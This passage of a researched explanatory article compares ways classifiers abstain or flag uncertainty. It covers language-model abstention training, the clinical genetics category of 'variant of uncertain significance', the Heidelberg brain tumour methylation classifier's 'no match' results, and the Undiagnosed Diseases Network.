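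- **An external threshold.** The model always answers, and a separate confidence score decides whether the user sees the answer. The score might come from a probe, or from semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers several times.

These methods are hard to compare because each answers a different share of the questions. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions wrongly, compared with 8% for the second, but it also answers only about 5% correctly, compared with 72%. Neither the share of wrong answers nor the share of correct ones shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain.

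In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore compared methods at the same coverage by setting an external threshold to match each trained model's coverage.

### What abstention training improves

At a fixed coverage, a method can reduce errors by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two exactly:

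selective risk = r₀/c − A − [(1 − c)/c] × D

Here r₀ is the original error rate, c is the coverage, A is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered, and D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and an external threshold withholds 30 of its answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors among 70 answers, or 23%. A model trained to abstain might also withhold 30 answers, 24 of which would have been wrong, but get four more of the remaining 70 questions right. That leaves 12 errors, or 17%. The trained model has the lower error rate although it is no better at selecting which questions to abstain on.

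Real results were similar. Across nine combinations of models and question sets, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer were ones the original model would have got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy and 59.5% for a weaker score based on the probability of the answer's words. TruthRL's remaining advantage over semantic entropy came from better answers.

The obvious next step is to train a model only to answer well, then filter its answers. The table shows the average selective risk at each abstention method's coverage. The last two columns use a probe as the confidence score.

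| Abstention method | Its own risk | Original model plus threshold | Accuracy training plus threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The combination clearly beats R-Tuning and UCPO but performs similarly to TruthRL. It won 17 of 27 comparisons against three versions of TruthRL. Nearly all of its advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B, and it did slightly worse on average with the other two.

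Training a model for accuracy gives an abstention the same reward as a wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of grading leads models to guess. Guessing does less harm if a filter withholds the bad guesses before anyone sees them. But the training can also weaken the model's confidence signals, so the developer should refit the probe that reads them afterwards.

These experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and factual questions with known answers. They don't show that a threshold would work as well on questions with no right answer or on inputs from an unknown class.

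#### Rewards that barely change behaviour

A reward for abstaining should control how often a model abstains. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, where p is the probability that the answer is right. The model should therefore answer when p is above 25% if abstaining earns −0.5, and only when p is above 75% if abstaining earns +0.5.

Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with both rewards for abstaining and with a reward of zero. Coverage, the share of questions the model answered, varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. On trivia questions, Llama answered 92.4% of the time with the highest reward and 91.7% with the lowest, although a higher reward for abstaining should make it answer less often.

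*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains how reinforcement learning can leave a model stuck abstaining. Training compares several responses to the same question. If the model abstains every time, all the responses earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the model towards answering. Developers often add a second term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but this pull can fade too. The experiments used small Qwen models, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, penalizing errors in training won't necessarily produce the level of caution that the penalty implies.

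### The cost of needless abstention

Whether an abstention is needless depends on what the model would have answered. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, it answered about another 62% of the test's questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 points, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. Abstaining on those questions was sensible unless a wrong answer does less than about a tenth as much harm as a right one does good.

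The balance is very different if nearly every input has a right answer. Suppose the clinic with 10,000 cases, 40 of them from unknown classes, used a model with the average error rates in the commit-abstain study. The model would correctly abstain on about 28 of the 40, but it would also abstain on almost 3,200 known cases. The added policy would cut those needless abstentions to about 1,260, which is still about 40 for every unknown case it caught.

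The clinic can reduce that number by adjusting an external threshold, but it will then get more wrong answers. If the model itself has been trained to abstain, a threshold can only withhold more answers, because it can't restore those the model never gave.

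## How clinical genetics classifies variants it cannot interpret

In clinical genetics, "we can't tell" is a formal result with defined limits. A laboratory that sequences a patient's genome finds about 5 million variants, which are places where the DNA differs from a reference sequence. Nearly all of them are harmless, but in a patient with a rare inherited disease, one or two may be the cause. Software removes most of the harmless variants, and scientists classify the rest.

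### The five categories

Most laboratories sort variants into five categories: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. A variant in the middle category is called a variant of uncertain significance, or VUS. The categories come from *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, which Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015) wrote for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and a partner organization, the Association for Molecular Pathology. In a survey cited by *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely*, 62 of 65 laboratories used these five categories.

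Richards and colleagues define "likely" as more than 90% certain, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. They chose it over the 95% used by an international cancer agency because they thought doctors and patients would accept a slightly higher risk of error.

This makes the VUS category a version of Chow's rule. The laboratory withholds both possible answers if neither reaches 90% probability. That threshold is the best choice if withholding an answer does a tenth as much harm as giving a wrong one, and a 95% threshold is best if it does a twentieth as much.

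The guidelines list 28 kinds of evidence and give each a strength. The table shows some of them.

| Source of evidence | Points towards disease | Points towards harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Population databases | Nobody in them has the variant (moderate) | More than 5% of gene copies have it (decisive alone) |
| Laboratory experiments | The gene's product is damaged (strong) | The product works normally (strong) |
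| Family | The variant is new in the patient, and both parents lack it (strong) | Relatives with the disease lack it (strong) |
| Type of change | It disables a gene whose loss is known to cause the disease (very strong) | It leaves the protein unchanged, with no other predicted effect (supporting) |
| Prediction software | Several programs predict damage (supporting) | Several programs predict none (supporting) |

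A set of rules then combines the evidence. For example, the rules classify a variant as likely pathogenic if it has one strong and one moderate piece of evidence for pathogenicity. If the evidence conflicts or doesn't satisfy any rule, the variant becomes a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) by default.

### Turning evidence into points

Most people Richards and colleagues consulted at a workshop wanted a points system. The group considered one but decided against it because exact points would suggest more precision than the science supported.

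In 2018, Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues showed in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* that the guidelines' rules already behaved much like a Bayesian framework, although the committee that wrote them hadn't had Bayes' rule in mind. In many of the rules, two pieces of evidence of one strength can replace one piece of the next strength up. Under Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds that a variant is pathogenic, so the factor for each strength must be the square of the factor for the strength below it. If very strong evidence multiplies the odds by 350, strong evidence multiplies them by √350, or 18.7, moderate evidence by 4.3 and supporting evidence by 2.08.

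Tavtigian, Boucher and Biesecker (2020) turned this into points in *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines*. Supporting evidence is worth 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8, and evidence that a variant is harmless gets negative points. Points add up because they are proportional to the logarithm of the odds:

new odds = starting odds × 350^(points/8)

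probability of being pathogenic = new odds / (1 + new odds)

The usual starting probability is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Tavtigian and colleagues reason that a test of many relevant genes might find about ten variants, one of which is the cause. With four points, the new odds are 1/9 × 18.7 = 2.08, and the probability is 2.08/3.08, or about 68%. Six points multiply the odds by about 81, which gives a probability of 90%.

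The categories in the next table follow the cut-offs in the British *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024* by Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues.

| Points | Probability of being pathogenic | Category |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5.1% | Likely benign |
| 0 | 10.0% | VUS |
| 2 | 32.5% | VUS |
| 4 | 67.5% | VUS |
| 5 | 81.2% | VUS |
| 6 | 90.0% | Likely pathogenic |
| 8 | 97.5% | Likely pathogenic |
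| 10 | 99.4% | Pathogenic |

A variant that nobody has studied has no points, so its probability of being pathogenic stays at the starting value of 10%, the bottom of the range for a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). A variant leaves the top of that range when its probability reaches 90%. A starting value below 10% would contradict the 2015 rules, because it would make a variant with no evidence likely benign, and the rules call such a variant a VUS.

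That is a problem when laboratories test healthy people, because a given variant is much less likely to cause disease in them. If the starting probability were 1%, six points would raise it to 45%, not 90%. For the same reason, most novelty flags are false alarms when unknown inputs are rare. Tavtigian, Boucher and Biesecker list the narrow range of starting probabilities as a weakness of their system.

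The calculation also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Prediction programs often rely on the same data, for instance, so Richards and colleagues count their predictions as a single piece of evidence.

Only two of the 18 combinations of evidence in the 2015 rules didn't fit the Bayesian version. The rules classified a variant with two strong pieces of evidence as pathogenic, but that evidence gives a 97.5% probability that the variant is pathogenic, short of the 99% that Tavtigian and colleagues required for that category. One very strong and one moderate piece give 99.4%, but the rules classified that variant as only likely pathogenic.

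Most variants get the same classification under the rules and the points. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* (2026) applied the points to 6,606 already classified variants, and 4.5% changed category. Of the 68 that stopped being VUS, 63 became benign or likely benign.

Laboratories also consider how many pieces of evidence make up the total, because they don't trust a single piece on its own. The British guidelines require at least two for any category other than VUS, except when a variant is so common that this alone makes it benign. A variant with one very strong piece of evidence therefore remains a VUS, even though its eight points correspond to a 97.5% probability of being pathogenic, well outside the 10% to 90% range.

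### VUS-low, VUS-mid and VUS-high

The category "variant of uncertain significance" (VUS) covers probabilities of pathogenicity from 10% to 90%, so it includes variants that are probably harmless and others that probably cause disease. Some laboratories have therefore split it into three subcategories for a decade or more. VUS-high variants have evidence that they could be pathogenic, but not enough for "likely pathogenic". The evidence for VUS-low variants leans toward benign. VUS-mid variants have roughly balanced evidence, or none.

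Treating balanced evidence and missing evidence alike loses information. A variant with one strong piece of evidence on each side scores 4 − 4 = 0, the same as a variant that nobody has studied. Yet somebody should recheck the conflicting evidence for the first and collect evidence for the second. Softmax loses information in a similar way when it gives the spork and the electricity bill the same probabilities.

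### What happened to 151,368 variants

In *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS*, Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues (2024) tested whether the subclasses predict how variants are later reclassified. They collected 151,368 variants from four American laboratories that had used subclasses for 10 to 15 years, each with its own criteria. For each variant, they compared its first category in the study period with its latest one. The periods differed by laboratory and fell between 2016 and early 2024.

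The table shows where the reclassified VUS ended up.

| First category | Total changed | To a lower VUS subclass | To benign or likely benign | To a higher VUS subclass | To pathogenic or likely pathogenic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VUS-high | 519 | 300 | 2 | – | 217 |
| VUS-mid | 2,218 | 1,497 | 405 | 233 | 83 |
| VUS-low | 893 | – | 804 | 89 | 0 |

VUS-high was the least stable category, with 10.2% of its variants reclassified, compared with 3.3% of all variants. But more than half of those reclassified variants moved to a lower VUS subclass. About 4% of VUS-high variants became pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

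Across all categories, variants moved towards benign 4.3 times as often as they moved towards pathogenic. Among those that left the VUS range, 1,211 moved towards benign and 300 towards pathogenic, so about 80% turned out to be probably harmless. This is consistent with the 75% to 95% given in an ACMG statement by Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026), *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*. It is also roughly what one would expect from a starting probability of 10%, which implies that nine out of ten unstudied variants are harmless.

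VUS-high was the exception. Of its variants that left the VUS range, 217 moved toward pathogenic and only 2 toward benign. Part of this imbalance comes from where the variants started, so it overstates how well the subclass predicts a variant's eventual classification. A VUS-high variant may need only one more piece of evidence to become likely pathogenic, but it needs much more evidence in the other direction to become likely benign. Many of the 300 that dropped to a lower subclass may eventually be classified as likely benign.

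None of the 893 changes in the classification of VUS-low variants was to pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The true share could still be as high as about 0.3%, but that is low enough that Bennett and colleagues suggest laboratories could play down these variants or leave them off reports.

The study provides less information about the variants whose classification didn't change. Two of the laboratories, Labcorp and Quest Diagnostics, had recorded every evaluation, and most of their variants had only one. Among variants with at least two, 12% changed classification at Labcorp and 25% at Quest. The overall figure of 3.3% is therefore low mostly because few variants were reevaluated. Reevaluated variants may also differ from the rest, for example because they appear in more patients.

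### Who gets an uncertain result

According to Mighton and colleagues, about a third of reports from multigene panels, which test many genes at once, include at least one variant of uncertain significance (VUS). The rate has risen as panels have grown, because each added gene may contain a variant that nobody can interpret. A panel for all disorders of brain development, for example, covers more genes than one for epilepsy alone, so it is more likely to find a VUS.

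ClinVar, a public database where laboratories share their classifications, holds more than 4 million different variants, and 78% of them have each been classified by only one laboratory. Mighton and colleagues infer that most have probably been found in only one person. By the reasoning behind the Good–Turing estimate, that many one-off variants suggest that many more remain unseen.

People from under-represented ancestry groups get more variants of uncertain significance (VUS), because population databases include fewer people like them and researchers have run fewer clinical studies in their communities. Suppose a harmless variant appears in 8% of the copies of a gene in one population. A database with thousands of people from that population would show that the variant is benign, since a frequency above 5% is enough to classify it that way. If the database has almost nobody from that population,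 the same variant looks extremely rare. Rarity counts as evidence that a variant causes disease, so the variant moves up into the VUS range or stays there.

The extra VUS therefore reflect gaps in the data, and those patients aren't necessarily more likely to have a disease-causing variant. Changing the threshold would give these patients more definite answers, but it wouldn't supply the missing evidence. Classifiers that abstain more often on under-represented groups can have the same problem.

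### The draft version 4

ACMG and its partners are revising the 2015 standard. The new version, SVC v4.0, keeps the five categories but replaces the combination rules with points, according to ACMG (2025). It will also define the three VUS subclasses, which laboratories have so far had to define for themselves.

The draft also caps the total points from similar evidence. One partner is ClinGen, an American project that assesses the evidence on genes and variants. In an example from its *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, observations of affected patients add up to 5.5 points, which a cap reduces to 5. Caps like this reduce the error from counting pieces of evidence as independent when they aren't.

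In March 2026, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues presented a test of the draft, *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*. They chose 30 variants to test different parts of the system and had specialists from clinical and research laboratories classify them, with an average of 26 classifications per variant. Everyone received the same supporting evidence, so the pilot tested whether people apply the rules in the same way. It couldn't show whether they would find the same evidence on their own, which is a large part of the job.

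On a simple three-level scale (pathogenic or likely pathogenic, VUS, and benign or likely benign), agreement was above 90% for 28 of the 30 variants. Agreement was lowest for a deletion, which 16 specialists called likely pathogenic and 10 called a VUS. Finer grades give doctors more information, but laboratories are more likely to disagree on them. On the full seven-level scale, which includes the VUS subclasses, only 19 variants had agreement above 90%, and four fell below 80%.

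Specialists also sometimes reached the category that the rules prescribed but thought it was wrong. For each of four variants, more than a fifth of them did. Three of the four are likely benign under the draft because of a single negative point, and for two of these, 42% of the specialists objected. One negative point lowers the probability that a variant is pathogenic to about 5%, which is low enough for "likely benign", but the point comes from one weak piece of evidence. Under the British two-piece rule, such a variant would remain a VUS.

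The new standard still seems to be unpublished as of early December 2026. Mighton and colleagues called it "upcoming" in April, and in August ClinGen still described its model as a draft that could change significantly. The agreement figures may not apply to the final version, since Biesecker and colleagues have been revising the parts that caused trouble.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

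When a laboratory calls a variant a VUS (variant of uncertain significance), it usually can't tell which of two known categories applies, "pathogenic" or "benign". In the cutlery example, this is closest to the blurred photo from the dark drawer. Testing the patient's parents or running a laboratory experiment can resolve the uncertainty, much as a second photo would show what was in the drawer. Calling a variant a VUS is therefore a way to abstain rather than to flag novelty.

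The points system shares a limitation with softmax. A points total works like the difference between two logits, and the probabilities of "pathogenic" and "benign" must add up to 100%. That leaves no room for a third answer, which is sometimes the right one. In Bennett and colleagues' study, one variant that began as a VUS-low for MODY, a form of diabetes that a change in a single gene can cause, was later reclassified as a likely risk allele for type 2 diabetes. A risk allele slightly raises the risk of a common disease but does not cause it alone. More evidence about MODY would never have produced that answer. Such cases were very rare, and the study found only four.

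Genes of uncertain significance, which have no established link to the patient's condition and often none to any disease, are closer to unknown classes. The list of known gene–disease links is like a classifier's list of known classes, and it may lack the right entry for this patient.

Richards and colleagues warn that the usual rules don't work for these genes. In a gene known to cause the patient's disease, a damaging variant that neither parent has is strong evidence. But everyone is expected to have about one new variant in the protein-coding part of the genome and about 100 in the whole genome, so finding one in a search of all 20,000 or so genes proves very little. Finding a variant that clearly disables a gene also proves very little in such a search, because many healthy people have some.

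A variant in such a gene therefore counts as a VUS, however damaging it looks. That can change if other patients with the same rare features are found to have damaging variants in the same gene. Evidence for a new class of input builds up similarly, for example when a system receives many similar photos of chopsticks.

Even here the comparison is loose. The laboratory already knows the gene's name and location and has a sick patient whose condition needs explaining, whereas a classifier that rejects a photo of chopsticks may have only a score.

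The two fields also differ in how often cases are uncertain. VUS made up 47% of the current classifications in Bennett and colleagues' study, excluding benign variants, whereas unknown classes made up 0.4% of cases in the earlier clinic example. If a developer used one "uncertain" label for everything a classifier rejects, the few inputs from unknown classes could easily be lost among the many that are merely hard to judge. Mighton and colleagues' proposal for genetics partly addresses this problem by having laboratories distinguish clearly between a VUS in an established disease gene and one in a gene of uncertain significance.

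Developers could also copy the way Bennett and colleagues checked the subclasses against later results. A skin-lesion program could grade each lesion it declines to diagnose as "probably benign", "no idea" or "probably cancer", and its developers could later compare the grades with the biopsies. If some lesions graded "probably benign" turned out to be cancer, the program would need a stricter limit for that grade. The comparison works for an unknown class only if whoever examines the biopsy can record a diagnosis that isn't on the program's list.

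## A brain tumour classifier that reports "no match"

Pathologists already use the Heidelberg classifier, a machine-learning system from Heidelberg University and the German Cancer Research Center that sorts tumours of the brain and spinal cord by chemical marks on their DNA. If no category scores high enough, the result is "no match". *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours* (Capper, Jones and colleagues, 2018) introduced the system, and hospitals around the world have sent it data through a website. *Advancing CNS tumor diagnostics with expanded DNA methylation-based classification* (Sill, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had analysed more than 160,000 samples by October 2024.

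### From tissue to scores

The marks are methyl groups, small chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. Each kind of cell has its own pattern of tags. A tumour largely keeps the pattern of the cell it grew from and adds new changes, so two tumours that look the same under a microscope can have different patterns.

1. A laboratory extracts DNA from the tumour and measures hundreds of thousands of sites. Each site gets a value between 0 and 1 for the share of DNA copies that carry the tag.
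2. The classifier uses the 10,000 most informative sites. It runs them through a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each vote for a class.
3. A second model turns the votes into probabilities, called calibrated scores. If the calibration is good, about 80% of the tumours that score 0.8 for a class belong to it.

Version 11, which most of the studies below used, has 91 classes, including nine for non-tumour tissue. The current version, 12.8, has 184 subclasses and was trained on 7,495 samples.

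As with softmax, the scores add up to 1 and there is no score for "none of these". With 91 classes, an unfamiliar tumour may well get a low score for every class, but this is not guaranteed.

A low score can also mean that the tumour resembles several related classes, so the classifier adds up the scores within each family of classes. *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics* (Capper, Stichel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, that scores 0.6 for one subtype, 0.2 for another and 0.13 for four more combined. No subtype reaches 0.9, but the family total is 0.93, so the classifier can still report "glioblastoma" without a subtype, which is often more useful than reporting no match.

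### What 0.9, 0.84 and 0.3 mean

| Highest score | Usual reading |
|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | Match |
| 0.84 to 0.9 | Acceptable to some laboratories if nothing else strongly contradicts it |
| 0.3 to 0.84 | A hint at best |
| Below 0.3 | No match |

On the tumours used to build the classifier, a cut-off of 0.84 best balanced accepting tumours that belong to a class against rejecting those that don't, and 0.96 was best at rejecting. Capper and colleagues chose 0.9 after testing some other tumours. The 0.3 limit comes from the website's automatic report, which listed only higher scores. The Heidelberg team looked for further evidence when a tumour scored between 0.5 and 0.84, and generally discarded anything lower. They were more lenient with samples that contained few tumour cells.

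The 0.84 and 0.96 figures come from tumours of known classes, as does the 95% accuracy that Sill and colleagues report for version 12.8, so they don't measure how the classifier handles tumours of unknown classes.

Al Sharie, Sawaftah and colleagues (2025), in *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis*, summarize the latest advice from cIMPACT-NOW, an international group that makes recommendations on classifying brain tumours. The group endorses 0.9 as the benchmark but treats the scores as a continuum. A score just below 0.9 can still support a diagnosis if the microscope findings and genetic tests also support it.

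### Why a tumour may not match

Drexler, Brembach and colleagues (2024), in *Unclassifiable CNS tumors in DNA methylation-based classification*, followed 1,481 patients who had surgery between 2018 and 2021. A Hamburg hospital ran their tumours through version 11 of the classifier. The highest score was at least 0.84 for 82% of the tumours, between 0.3 and 0.84 for 12.9% (191), and below 0.3 for 4.6% (69).

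Most of the 69 were probably not new diseases. Pathologists using a microscope diagnosed 22 of them as glioblastomas, and others as familiar types such as astrocytoma and ganglioglioma. The unmatched samples tended to have lower tumour purity, meaning that they contained more normal cells. The laboratory measures all the cells together, so normal cells shift the result. Suppose a site carries the tag on 90% of DNA copies in a tumour and 10% in normal brain. A sample that is half tumour will measure 50%, which is typical of neither the tumour nor normal brain.

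The unmatched samples were also more likely than those scoring between 0.3 and 0.84 to come from tumours that had returned after radiotherapy. Drexler and colleagues suspect that radiation alters the tissue in ways that hide the original pattern. They examined these factors one at a time, so the study can't show whether radiotherapy matters apart from its effect on purity. Either way, these samples are more like degraded examples of a known category than examples of a new one.

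In the Swedish study *DNA methylation profiling improves routine diagnosis of paediatric central nervous system tumours*, Schepke, Löfgren and colleagues (2022) ran version 11 on tumours from 240 children. They looked individually at the 13 unmatched tumours, which scored below 0.3. The table shows the likely reasons for the low scores.

| Likely reason | Tumours |
|---|---|
| Only 20% to 40% of the cells were tumour cells | 6 |
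| A known type that was missing from the classifier's list | 1 |
| A known type with an unusual chromosome loss | 1 |
| Probably a rare type that nobody had defined yet | 5 |

So six of the 13 probably belonged to unknown classes, although doctors already had a name for one of them. Other unmatched samples are outside the classifier's task. Capper and colleagues show one that was probably a cancer that had spread to the brain from another organ.

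### Longer waits for treatment decisions

In Hamburg, the median time from surgery to a treatment decision was 17 days for patients whose tumours scored below 0.3 and 9 days for those with scores between 0.3 and 0.84. The unmatched cases also went more often to the hospital's tumour board, the group of specialists that recommends treatment.

Glioblastoma patients with unmatched tumours started follow-up treatment after a median of 38.5 days, compared with 29 days for those with matched tumours. Their median survival was 12 months, compared with 16 months for the matched group. Drexler and colleagues conclude that failing to classify a tumour has a significant adverse effect on patients.

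The study doesn't establish this, because whatever makes a tumour hard to classify can also make it hard to treat. For example, when a tumour has come back after radiotherapy, doctors have fewer good options and more to discuss, whatever the classifier reports. Five of the 22 unmatched glioblastomas came from patients who had already had radiotherapy and chemotherapy. The unmatched glioblastomas also had fewer of the usual chromosome changes: 32% had lost a copy of chromosome 10, compared with 63% of the matched ones. Normal cells may have hidden the changes, or some of these tumours may have been a different disease. Either way, the study isn't comparing similar groups of patients.

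A "no match" result could still cause some of the delay, since doctors may order more tests and wait for the results. A better study would compare patients with similar tumours and treatment histories, and record what doctors did after receiving the classifier's result. Drexler and colleagues advise planning treatment early if the findings from surgery and microscopy suggest glioblastoma. That advice seems sensible whatever caused the delays.

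### Trying again with a newer version

When Drexler and colleagues ran the 69 unmatched tumours through version 12.8, 46 received an assignment, but only 6 of those scored above 0.84. The other 40 scored in the middle range, and 23 tumours still had no match. The most common new assignments were glioblastoma, with ten tumours, and a cancer of the nerve sheath, with five. Most of the new assignments were weak matches to diseases that were already well known.

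The Swedish results were better. Version 12.5 gave 5 of the 13 unmatched tumours a score of at least 0.84.

Sill and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using 97,213 samples that scored at least 0.7 with version 12.8. Version 11 reached that score for only 82% of them. The comparison favours the new version, because it leaves out every sample that version 12.8 couldn't classify. Of the roughly 17,500 samples that only the new version could classify, about 24% were glioblastomas of well-known subtypes or a common kind of astrocytoma. The older version already had classes for these tumours, but it probably needed more examples or better-drawn boundaries.

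*DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas* (2026) notes that the same tumour may get a different result because the classifier's list of classes has changed. A result is hard to interpret without the classifier's version number.

### New tumour types among the unmatched samples

Some unmatched samples did lead to new diagnoses. As these samples accumulated on the website, the Heidelberg team plotted them with methods that place samples with similar methylation patterns close together. A tight group away from all the known types was a candidate for a new type. The team then used gene sequencing, tissue stains and patients' records to look for other features that the samples in the group shared.

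One type that emerged from this work is the diffuse glioneuronal tumour with oligodendroglioma-like features and nuclear clusters, or DGONC. These tumours typically lack one copy of chromosome 14. The World Health Organization (WHO) included DGONC in its 2021 classification of brain tumours. Another new type, GTAKA, often contains a fused NTRK gene. Existing drugs can target this fusion, so identifying the tumour can give a patient another treatment option.

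The Swedish study describes two patients with recurrent tumours that version 11 couldn't classify. One of the tumours had returned three times despite intensive treatment. Version 12.5 assigned both to newly defined types, with scores of 0.97 or higher. In both cases, the original tumour and the relapse were classified as the same type, which makes a chance result less likely.

Finding such types takes a very large number of samples. Sill and colleagues studied 14 rare subclasses and estimated that, at 1,236 tumours a month, collecting ten new cases of one of them would take an average of 2.9 years. That is about one case in 4,300 tumours. The Hamburg hospital, with 1,481 tumours in four years, would see a given rare type about once every 12 years, so it could hardly recognize it as a distinct type.

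Sill and colleagues think that few clearly distinct types remain undiscovered, because the number of new classes has levelled off. Their data are weak evidence for this, because the analysis covers only samples that version 12.8 could already place, and samples of an undiscovered type would mostly be among those it couldn't. The database also has few samples from poorer countries. Several of the researchers co-founded the company that now sells the classifier, which gives them a stake in how complete it looks.

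A class on the list isn't necessarily an established disease, either. In version 12.8, each class has an evidence grade from a to d. Grade a means the class is identical to a WHO tumour type, while grade d means the only evidence for it is a cluster on a plot. Even if a tumour scores 0.95 for a grade d class, the patient's doctor will know little about how to treat it.

### Confident labels for the wrong tissue

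A cut-off helps only when an unfamiliar sample gets a low score. In *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors*, Moosa, Alanany and colleagues (2026) tested two classifiers on samples from 96 children in Qatar. The classifiers were Heidelberg version 12.8 and Methylscape, a similar system from the US National Institutes of Health. Ten of the samples were abnormal brain tissue that wasn't a tumour.

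Methylscape labelled three of those ten as low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour, with scores above 0.9. They were a malformed cluster of blood vessels, a lesion from the genetic condition tuberous sclerosis, and a patch of brain that had developed abnormally. Pathologists re-examined the tissue and confirmed the labels were wrong. Trusting the labels could have led to a child receiving unnecessary cancer treatment.

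The Heidelberg classifier didn't make this mistake. It gave only two of the ten samples a score above 0.9, and whenever it scored one above 0.3, it correctly identified the tissue as normal. But it also matched fewer of the 75 brain and spinal tumours at the broadest level of classification, 79% compared with 92% for Methylscape. Ten samples are too few to show which system makes the better trade-off.

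The Heidelberg classifier can make the opposite mistake. In the Swedish study, version 11 labelled eight tumours as normal or reactive brain tissue, with scores of at least 0.84. Only 15% to 50% of the cells in these samples were tumour cells, so the label may have fit most of each sample, but it was wrong about the patient. Brain scans had shown a tumour in all eight children, so their doctors had good reason to disregard the label. In Brazil, Euzébio, Silva and colleagues (2025) found in *Use of DNA Methylation Profiling as a Molecular Classification Tool* that version 12.8 classified 19 of 182 children's tumour samples as normal tissue. They blamed the samples and excluded them. The classifier gave 135 of the remaining 163 samples a score of at least 0.9, a success rate of 83%, or 74% if the 19 are counted.

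## How undiagnosed cases are re-examined and new diseases recognized

*Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* (Rockowitz, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 55% and 67% of patients with a suspected genetic disease get no definite diagnosis from sequencing. Some have a known disease that the laboratory missed, while others have a disease that nobody has described yet. The two groups look the same at first, so the same follow-up has to work for both.

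Harvard Medical School's *The Undiagnosed Diseases Network identifies the rarest of diseases* describes Brendon Paradis, who began losing his sight in his mid-20s and was blind by 37. No specialist could identify the disease. Doctors had attributed his father's vision loss to retinitis pigmentosa, a known genetic condition that Brendon didn't have. Brendon got a diagnosis in 2019 through his young son Keegan, whose eye inflammation had shown up in a routine exam. Both had ROSAH syndrome, an inherited disease with fewer than 70 known patients. Keegan now gets treatment that may save his sight.

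### The Undiagnosed Diseases Network

Keegan's diagnosis came from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network (UDN), a research programme that the US National Institutes of Health funds for patients whom ordinary medicine has failed to diagnose. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network's *Manual of Operations* (2026) describes what happens to a case:

1. The patient, a parent or a doctor submits it, with medical records and a letter of recommendation. A language model summarizes the records for the reviewers.
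2. Doctors at one of the network's hospitals read the summary and the records. They list the possible diagnoses, weigh the evidence for each, and decide how much further to go.
3. Some patients get only this review, which may end in a suggested test or referral. Others get remote consultations, a full examination on site, or laboratory research. The tests can include new genome sequencing and RNA sequencing, which shows how cells are using their genes.
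4. The team enters any diagnosis with a grade: certain, highly likely, tentative or low.

The reviewers also record symptoms in terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary arranged as a tree, with broad terms branching into specific ones. If one doctor writes "fits" and another "convulsions", both are recorded as the same term, so a computer can compare the two patients. The tree also allows partial matches, such as between a specific kind of seizure and seizures in general.

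By 30 June 2026, the Undiagnosed Diseases Network had received 8,967 cases and evaluated 3,334 people remotely or in person, according to its *Quarterly Report Summer 2026* (2026). Of those evaluated, 1,054, or just under a third, had a certain or highly likely diagnosis. They make up only about 12% of the cases submitted, because more than half of all cases received only a record review.

The network also counts 97 newly described conditions, so most of the 1,093 diagnoses (some people have two) were probably of known diseases, even in a programme for the hardest cases.

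People without a diagnosis stay on file. They can't appeal the decision on how far to investigate, but they can ask for their case to be reviewed again if they have new symptoms, new test results or a newly affected relative. Evaluation can also help people who remain undiagnosed. *Health service access and delivery for people living with rare disorders* describes focus groups in which adults who were still undiagnosed valued the evaluation because it validated their concerns and improved their dealings with doctors, though only six such adults took part.

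### Why one patient is seldom enough

Suppose sequencing shows that a sick child has a new variant, absent from both parents, in a gene not linked to any known disease. The variant may have nothing to do with the illness, because healthy people also have an average of about one new protein-coding variant each.

A second patient can provide evidence that a new variant in a particular gene caused the first patient's disease. If all 20,000 or so genes were equally likely to have a new variant, the chance that a particular unrelated patient also had one in the same gene would be about 1 in 20,000. So if a doctor already knows of another child with the same rare combination of symptoms, and that child turns out to have a new variant in the same gene, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

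Chance is a much better explanation for a match if someone found the second patient by searching a large database for the gene. Among 120,000 people, about six would have a new variant in that gene by chance. The match then means little unless the patients also share unusual symptoms. Developmental delay is so common among these patients that sharing it is almost no evidence.

### Finding the second patient

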